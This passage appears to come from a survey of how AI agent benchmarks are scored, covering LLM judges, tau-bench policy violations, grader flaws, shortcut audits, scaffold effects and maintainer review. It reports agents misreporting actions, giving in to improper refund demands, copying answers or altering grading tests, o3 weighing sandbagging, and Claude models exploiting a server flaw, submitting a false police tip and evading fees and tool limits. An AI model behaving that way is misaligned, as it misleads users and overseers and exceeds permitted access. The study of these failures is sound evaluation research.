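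To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted needless steps, made-up facts and tool failures into good trajectories and labelled each step. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE labelled efficiency correctly 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the trajectory without an evidence bank. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the evidence bank raised accuracy from 55.7% to 70.5%. On a second dataset, it made little difference to any judge except Llama. High accuracy can also result from faulty steps being rare. If only one step in ten was faulty, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time.

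### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can pass tau-bench's database comparison after breaking the company's policy. To find out how often this happens, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each of the shop and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged the runs with the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript in front of it. A fully compliant success had to meet six conditions as well as tau-bench's own:

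- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- What it said about the policy was true.
- What it said it had done matched its tool calls.
- The data it reported matched what the tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions, or explained why it hadn't.

| Model | Shop: passed tau-bench | Shop: also met all six conditions | Airline: passed tau-bench | Airline: also met all six conditions |
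|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes failed at least one condition, depending on the model and the domain. On shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 was ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking by tau-bench's own score but well behind it once the conditions were applied. The conditions also lowered GPT-5's chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a shop task from 58% to 24%.

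GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors', which would be a serious weakness if nobody had checked its judgments. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged for violations. They confirmed 30 of the 32 for GPT-5, 34 of the 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 60 of the 63 for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 passed about 120 of its 200 airline runs, so its confirmed cases make up about a quarter of its successes. They read only flagged successes, so the check couldn't show how many violations the judge had missed.

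Cao's team calls these runs "corrupt successes", which is harsh for some of them, since giving a customer a slightly wrong account of a rule counts as much as issuing a refund that the policy forbids. Of the violations in GPT-5's flagged airline runs, 35% were actions that broke policy, 30% were false statements about the policy, and 19% were mismatches between what the agent said it had done and its tool calls. GPT-5 repeatedly promised a change after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call. A run like that can pass the database comparison only if the promised change wasn't part of the goal, so the score is accurate about the database even though the customer was misled about the change.

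Some successes were accidental. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. If the action would have been a mistake, the agent passed because the conversation ended before it could act.

### Failures that were the benchmark's fault

Reading the records can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs, compared what they found with reports from organisations that test AI systems, and sorted the problems into three threats:

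- **Internal validity.** The score misstates what the agent can do in the test. Shortcuts can inflate it, and a missing tool or a grading bug can deflate it.
- **External validity.** The agent really has the ability that the test measures, but this doesn't make it useful in practice. For instance, maintainers would not accept about half of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the tests.
- **Safety.** The score conceals harmful behaviour. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the repository.

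The first two threats roughly correspond to two inferences in Kane's chain, from score to ability and from ability to performance in use. The third is separate, because a very capable agent can still do things that no company would allow.

The case study used runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers started with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly, since either pattern suggests a faulty task. They used these tasks to write marking instructions. LLM judges then decided whether each run should have passed, using the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the answer key, but without seeing the result. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

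Half of the tasks, 25 in all, were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the flawed tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original benchmark had understated their reliability by nearly half. These figures imply an average pass^5 of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

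The search started with tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks will raise agents' scores even if the tasks are fair. The hand checks are the main protection against this. It also helps that another team, Cuadron and colleagues, had found many of the same errors.

The nine contradictory answer keys also complicate Cao's results. If Cao's agents attempted those tasks, they could pass only by breaking the policy, and the judge would flag a violation that the benchmark required. This probably explains few of the flagged successes, because agents rarely passed the flawed tasks, but it is a reason to check the task for errors before attributing a violation to the agent.

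**Giving in to customers.** In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to make an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues had a judge look for runs in which the agent gave in by granting an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

An improper refund changes the database, so tau-bench would normally fail these runs anyway, but its score doesn't show the type of failure. An airline loses money when an agent gives improper refunds, whereas a customer who is wrongly refused a valid request can still call back and ask for a person. Kirgis's team concludes that some models would probably "degrade catastrophically" with real customers who push back. Results from 13 tasks with simulated customers can't support so strong a conclusion, but the difference between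 the two models is a good reason to test for the problem.

### Testing the judges

All of these studies depend on LLM judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such judges on runs whose exact faults were known. The runs come from a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm that the order is eligible for a refund. It then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case on, and replies to the customer.

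A script carried out the procedure correctly in 100 cases. A program then made 300 faulty copies of these runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. It made one change in each copy and replayed it so that the tools' responses were real. For four kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, the final reply stayed the same word for word.

Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, first judged the runs from only the customer's request and the final reply. Depending on the kind of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs in which the reply hadn't changed. This looks like partial success at finding faults, but the judge had seen exactly the same text for the clean originals and flagged them just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures detection as

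Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

Δ was zero for these four kinds of fault, which illustrates the earlier argument about graders and states. Without the clean originals for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the judge caught up to three-quarters of some faults.

The same model then received the whole trajectory and an instruction to check every step. It flagged all 200 faulty runs with unchanged replies and none of the 100 clean runs. These are the totals for all six kinds of fault:

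| Checker | Faulty runs flagged (of 300) | Clean runs flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 184 | 33 |
| A check of the final outcome | 125 | 0 |
| A program with eight rules | 200 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 257 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 297 | 100 |

(The row for the final outcome follows from the design, because 125 of the faults led to a wrong refund or a wrongly handled case and the other 175 did not.)

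Checking only the outcome would have missed more than half of the faults, including every case where the agent skipped the eligibility check on a full-price refund. Llama 3.1 8B would rank first in the table if judges were compared only by the share of faults they catch, but it also flagged every clean run, so its verdicts don't help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

The step-by-step judge was weak at catching one kind of fault, in which a program added an invented promise to the reply. The program used four such promises. The judge caught one of them every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. After subtracting false alarms, it was hardly better at catching this fault than the judge that saw only the request and reply. Having the full record didn't make the model check the last message against that record.

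The results depended on the model's instructions as well as the record it saw. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, Δ for faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. An evaluator who gives a judge the full log and asks whether the agent did a good job may therefore miss faults that are visible in the log.

A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs the judge flagged would be faulty.

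The perfect result probably overstates how well step-by-step checking works. Every clean run followed the same short script, each faulty run had one inserted fault, and Mohammadi notes that the mix of faults differs from what a real agent produces. The hand-checked verdicts in Cao's study are a better guide to how judges perform on real runs. About 5% of the successes flagged in that study were false alarms, some caused by harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable".

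The eight-rule program caught every fault of four kinds without using a language model as a judge. It missed all the invented promises because none of its rules covered the wording of the reply. It also missed every run in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An added rule that required the steps in a fixed order caught all 50 of those runs without flagging any clean ones, but the clean runs all came from one script. When Mohammadi applied the rule to runs by an actual agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed.

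### Objections to scoring the path

That result illustrates the most common objection to scoring the path, that a task can have many good ones. Kim and colleagues likewise object that datasets with only one correct trajectory per request penalise valid alternatives, and that listing every alternative would be too expensive. GAIA does not score the path, partly because a task can have several good ones.

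A good approach is to score whether a run meets certain conditions, instead of whether it follows a prescribed sequence of steps. "Confirm eligibility before refunding" rules out the dangerous shortcut of refunding without a check, but lets the agent do everything else in any order. Gaia2's verifier works in much the same way. Evaluators can still choose bad conditions, as AgentFaultBench arguably did by requiring reads that GPT-4.1 didn't need.

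A more basic objection is that users want results, so an agent that gets the right one deserves credit however it got there. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. At Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that skips the eligibility check on a full-price refund still pays out the right amount, but the same habit would cost the company money with customers who aren't eligible.

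Including more ineligible customers in the test would reveal this habit in the outcomes, and it would take less work than reading every log. But someone has to notice the habit before they can design a test for it. Kirgis's team makes a related point about benchmarks in general, that designers can't foresee every way an agent will solve a task. Reading records therefore helps improve outcome tests by showing designers which ones to add.

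TRACE's hallucination score depends on the agent's written reasoning, but Mohammadi notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Developers could also train agents to write reasoning that judges like, which would raise the score without improving the agent.

Evaluators can avoid this by scoring only what they can observe: tool calls, tool results and messages to the user. Cao and colleagues do this by comparing what an agent read, did and said, without assuming anything about what the model was thinking. They acknowledge that such an audit can't detect bad reasoning that happens to lead to correct behaviour.

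Kirgis's team wants logs to include the agent's reasoning because its intentions often appear there before it acts on them. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. These positions are compatible if investigators read the rest of a run closely when the reasoning is troubling but base the score on the agent's actions.

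Judges also cost money and make mistakes, and a language model that checks another may itself need checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a poor agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that judging a log costs less than running more tests, because the judge goes through it only a few times. In Mohammadi's experiment, though, taking a majority vote of three verdicts added cost without a measurable gain.

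People ultimately have to check a sample of the runs themselves, including runs that the judge passed. Suppose Cao's team had also read half of the 88 GPT-5 airline successes that the judge hadn't flagged, and found two violations. That would suggest about four among the 88, raising the total from 30 to 34. Without such a sample, a low count could mean either that the agent committed few violations or that the judge missed many of them.

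### Records of actions on real websites

On the live web, the record of a run may be the only evidence of what the agent did. An evaluator can compare a simulated clinic's database before and after a run, but can't do that with a database that belongs to someone else.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later expanded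 to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed access so that Claude could be graded on real-world tasks.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain a description.

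The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. People can argue about this because the transcript contains both the instructions and what Claude typed. But people don't always read transcripts promptly, and Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, ten weeks later.

Another case comes from a researcher's statistics project, not a test. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. Paying would presumably have produced the same figures, so the researcher couldn't have discovered the problem by checking them.

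These cases show what a transcript can reveal, but they aren't evidence that a particular scoring rule passed a bad run. They also can't show how common such actions are because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Anthropic has since built software that blocked all of the described actions in tests, but those tests didn't measure how well it would handle actions that nobody has found yet. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

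## Audits of interactive benchmarks

A benchmark with an environment can check what an agent did, but its scores can still be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues read run records and found faults in half of tau-bench's airline tasks, including unclear instructions for the simulated customers. Other researchers have audited a wide range of interactive benchmarks and found some scores too high and others too low.

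### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a valid score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing result indicates real success.

A dental errand would lack task validity if only one appointment were free, and outcome validity if its grader ignored the old Thursday appointment. Short-answer tests can also lack task validity, if the model has memorised the answer, or outcome validity, if the answer key is wrong.

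Zhu, Jin and colleagues studied 17 popular agent benchmarks and turned the problems they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items. They then applied the whole checklist to ten of the 17. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every standard for reporting results. These are some of the problems:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect on scores |
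|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | Agents can alter the tests that grade them | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests try too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | Lenient text matching and an unchecked LLM judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
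| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Real websites changed after the grader was written | 28 points too low for one agent |

The figures for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer measure what an agent could gain from the flaw, not what ordinary agents did gain. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying in practice because they come from real agents' work. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena. An agent asked to work out how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes" and got the point, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

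### The agent that did nothing

In tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, slightly more than an agent running on GPT-4o. In the tasks the empty agent passed, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that reads the policy and refuses leaves the same database as an agent that ignores the customer, so a grader that compares only databases passes both.

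Tasks that require a refusal are still useful, because an airline needs agents that refuse improper requests. An agent that gives in to the customer will fail them, which is how GPT-4o could score lower than an agent that did nothing. The problem is combining these tasks with the others in one total. A designer could instead pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows and give credit only for handling both correctly, so that an agent that did nothing would score zero.

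Researchers have since repaired parts of the benchmark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents, now directs readers of its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page to a version without 24 faulty tasks. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o agent's success rate rose from 42% to 55% when tasks with wrong answer keys were excluded.

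According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the March 2026 corrections in τ³-Bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven in which the paper had found an ambiguous policy. The developers clarified those seven by changing individual customers' instructions, but they did not change the ambiguous policy clauses. Of two tasks that depend on the same clause, one now requires the agent to allow a workaround and the other requires it to refuse. Anyone who writes a new task under that clause will have to guess which answer is right.

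In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench. They made wrong versions of each task's reference solution, for example by removing one step or changing one value slightly. The graders handled every version correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, they accepted at least one wrong version and caught only 53% of the wrong versions on average. An agent that did nothing still got full marks on 23 airline tasks. That is 46% of the airline set if it still has 50 tasks, so the do-nothing problem may have grown.

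The same team confirmed grading errors in five other benchmarks. In DeepSWE, which tests long programming tasks, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing. Some errors made the graders too strict, but most made them too lenient.

### Scores earned without the ability

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked at what agents did with such weaknesses. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn its score. The protocol covers everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader works.

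For each run, their audit asks three questions:

1. Did the benchmark expose something that gave an unintended way to score, such as a published solution or a file used for grading?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the grader give credit for the result?

A run counts as a case if a broken grader gives full marks to an invalid submission, even if the agent didn't try to cheat. Opening a hidden file without using it doesn't count.

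An LLM judge answers these questions from the run record, and the researchers check that the evidence it cites exists. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions.

The audit covered 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks:

| Runs audited | Number | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (science questions) | 494 | 331 (67%) |
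| AutoLab (research and optimisation tasks) | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| Five benchmarks, suspicious-looking runs only | 478 | 55 (12%) |
| FrontierSWE, NL2Repo-Bench, DeepSWE and a web search test | 557 | 21 (4%) |
| Five other test sets | 820 | 0 |

Overall, 18% of the runs were cases, but that figure is a poor guide to interactive benchmarks in general because three-quarters of the cases came from Frontier Science. Without it, the share falls to 5%. The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs. Of the agents' 960 attempts on that benchmark, about a third both passed and were cases.

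Frontier Science grades written answers to science questions, not changes that agents make to an environment. Agents are supposed to work out the answers themselves, but when they had web access, they often found the paper a question was based on and copied its solution. This is a serious problem for a test of scientific reasoning, although finding the right paper would be good work in a test of research skills.

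Shao and colleagues measure score inflation as

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>,

where *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They could calculate it for five cases, and it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. At the top of the range, a grader had given full marks to an empty submission. On Frontier Science, answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the others averaged 0.40.

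These gaps show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but not how inflated a typical score is, because only cases with a suitable comparison were included. The Frontier Science gap is also less certain than one from a controlled experiment, because the agents determined which runs involved copying, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

### Does realism create more shortcuts?

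Shao and colleagues argue that every gain in realism gives agents new ways to score without the intended ability. They describe five stages, which can overlap in one benchmark:

| Kind of test | What it adds | What can replace the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Repeatable comparisons | Remembering or finding the answers |
| Simulated users and LLM judges | Conversation and open-ended answers | Steering the simulator or the judge |
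| Sandboxes | Tools and feedback | Working out how a program generates the tasks |
| Containers | Real code and files | Reaching material meant for the grader |
| Live or adaptive tests | Changing tasks and repeated feedback | Using the feedback to find the answer |

An agent that can open and change files has more ways to affect its score than a model that answers with one letter. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an extreme example, an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran in an environment that the agent could alter.

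But the audit's rates don't show that more realistic tests have more inflated scores. Science questions had the highest rate, while several sets of software tasks had no cases. The rates also aren't a fair test of the claim, because the researchers preselected runs from some benchmarks and not from others. Realism seems to increase the number of weaknesses that designers have to look for, and the number that remain depends on how well they do this.

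Short-answer tests have fewer weaknesses, but a model can get full marks by memorising a leaked answer, such as "Tuesday at 10:00" in the closed-book version of the dental errand. In the state-scored version, an agent that knows the right time still has to make one appointment and cancel another. State scoring gives less protection against leaks in software repair, where an agent that finds a published fix can copy it into the repository.

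Memorisation is also harder to detect than copying during a run. The record of a run includes any visit to a paper the agent copied from, but it may contain no sign that a model remembered the solution from training. Three of the 53 hand-labelled runs involved memorisation, and Shao and colleagues treated them as outside the scope of their audit.

The makers of a short-answer test can write new questions and keep them private, but new tasks won't help an interactive test if agents can still reach the grading files. Designers have to block access to those files and check for shortcuts again whenever the tasks, scaffold or grader change, since a stronger agent may find one that earlier agents missed.

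### Successful runs that failed

The audits above mostly found graders that were too lenient. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for successes that the grader had missed. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on simulated shopping sites, forums, maps and other websites. GPT-5.5 attempted all of them in four settings, always with software that kept a structured memory of its progress. In two of the settings, it also received written guidance on how to use the sites. People then reviewed every run that the automatic grader had marked as a failure.

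| Setting | Passed by the grader | Passed after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guidance, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers changed 47 of the 468 failures to passes, between 9 and 14 in each setting. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, successful changes that the grader didn't detect, and agents that reached the right result but ended the run in a way the grader didn't accept. Some of these are ordinary short-answer grading errors, since many WebArena tasks ask for information.

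The corrections also affect comparisons between settings. Given ten more steps without guidance, the agent completed six fewer tasks by the grader's count, but one fewer after review. A developer who trusted the original scores might have concluded that longer runs hurt performance, when most of the difference came from grading errors.

Nobody reviewed the 192 passes, so every correction changed a fail to a pass. About a quarter of the passes would have to be wrong to cancel out the corrections. The checklist team's estimate that WebArena scores can be up to 5.2 points too high suggests that some of them were wrong. The corrections raised scores by more than that, 7.1 points on average, so the grader was probably too strict overall. However, the two estimates come from different agents and different sets of tasks.

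### The same model in another scaffold

A correct grader still measures a model and its scaffold together. To see how much the scaffold matters, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared scaffold. They kept each benchmark's tasks and its rules for success, then compared the new scores with the published ones. These are some of the results, in percent:

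| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score in the shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| tau-bench, shop | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| tau-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2 | 44.0 |
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| tau2-bench, shop | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

Some changes come from how the scaffold handles a model's actions. On the database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same knowledge of databases under both scaffolds, but the original one made models write their actions as text and often couldn't parse GPT-3.5-Turbo's output. The shared scaffold uses structured tool calls, which avoid most of these errors.

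On the shop tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo swapped places in the shared scaffold, with GPT-3.5-Turbo ahead. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the better agent, because the shared scaffold probably suited some models badly, and a comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same scaffold. In that scaffold, GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored more than twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash, a far newer model, which got 24.4%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Retail* page lists GPT-4o at 62.6% on the same tasks, close to the published figure.

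The comparison has other weaknesses. Published scores may reflect different model versions or settings, and the shared scaffold's step limit accounted for about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures. Even so, swings of 30 points are larger than most differences between leading models. The choice of scaffold has little effect on closed-book exams, which have no action loop, but it can change scores on search tests with short answers. On one such web search test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59% in the original scaffold and 71% in the shared one, with live web access in both.

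### Cost and repeatability

Interactive tests cost much more to run than short-answer tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that running tau-bench's 50 airline tasks cost $10.73 with DeepSeek V3, or about 21 cents per task, and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, or $3.61 per task. Most of the exam items in the pool behind PACE, the cheap proxy for agent scores, cost less than two cents each. An airline task therefore costs at least ten times as much as a typical exam item, and about 180 times as much with an expensive model.

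Price isn't a good guide to performance. In early 2025, a run of tau-bench's retail tasks cost $41.32 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,135.22 with GPT-4.5, yet their scores differed by less than two points. Measuring reliability costs more because each task has to be repeated. Eight attempts at each airline task would have cost about $1,440 with Claude Opus 4.1.

Interactive benchmarks can also be slow to run. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on tasks that span several real websites. The average time per task ranged from 1.1 minutes for the fastest system to 29.9 minutes for the slowest. The slowest would need about 99 hours to do all 198 tasks one after another.

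Interactive tests are harder to repeat than exams. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, 22 failed the tasks' tests, ten gave no verdict and one environment wouldn't build. They attribute these problems to their own setup, not to the graders, but another laboratory could easily have similar problems and wrongly blame the agent.

Interactive tests also need maintenance, which can make old scores obsolete. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed those that the latest models always solved. Developers have to rerun their agents before comparing them with results on the new version.

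Because live websites change, Xu, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the date of each evaluation. Saved copies of pages don't change, but they can make the task easier. In UniACE, GPT-4o mini scored 30.6% on research tasks with the live web and 68.3% with saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, so part of the gap did not reflect its ability. The agent also had far fewer irrelevant pages to search in the saved collection, which came from the sources listed for the tasks.

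None of this is unique to state-scored tests, because research tasks can end in a written answer. Repeatability is mainly an advantage of closed-book tests with exact answer keys. Using an LLM judge can remove that advantage. Zhang, Bai and colleagues submitted identical input twice on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark in which a language model grades the answers, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

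### Would a maintainer accept the work?

A benchmark can have a fair task, a working grader and a suitable scaffold and still poorly measure how useful an agent is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this for software repair. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models for three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

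The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's repairs, for instance, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even when METR counted any repair that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still about half of those on the tests.

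Maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, failures that the tests had missed. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The tests weren't designed to detect those problems, but they matter to the people who will have to maintain the code.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests look for a function with a particular name. A repair can solve the problem without that function, so many valid solutions fail. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected repair for one of 27 problems, so this assumption probably had little effect on the result.

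The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, with no feedback from the maintainers, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected repair. Clearer instructions about a project's style might have prevented many rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. METR also found that maintainers' approval had risen more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

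METR doesn't object to using SWE-bench Verified to compare models. Newer models generally did better on both measures. But GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models did, so two models with similar test scores could produce different amounts of acceptable work.

The study didn't compare maintainers' decisions with exam scores, so it can't show whether a short-answer test would have predicted those decisions better or worse than the automatic tests did. A proxy such as PACE predicts the automatic test score, so it would have the same 24-point gap.
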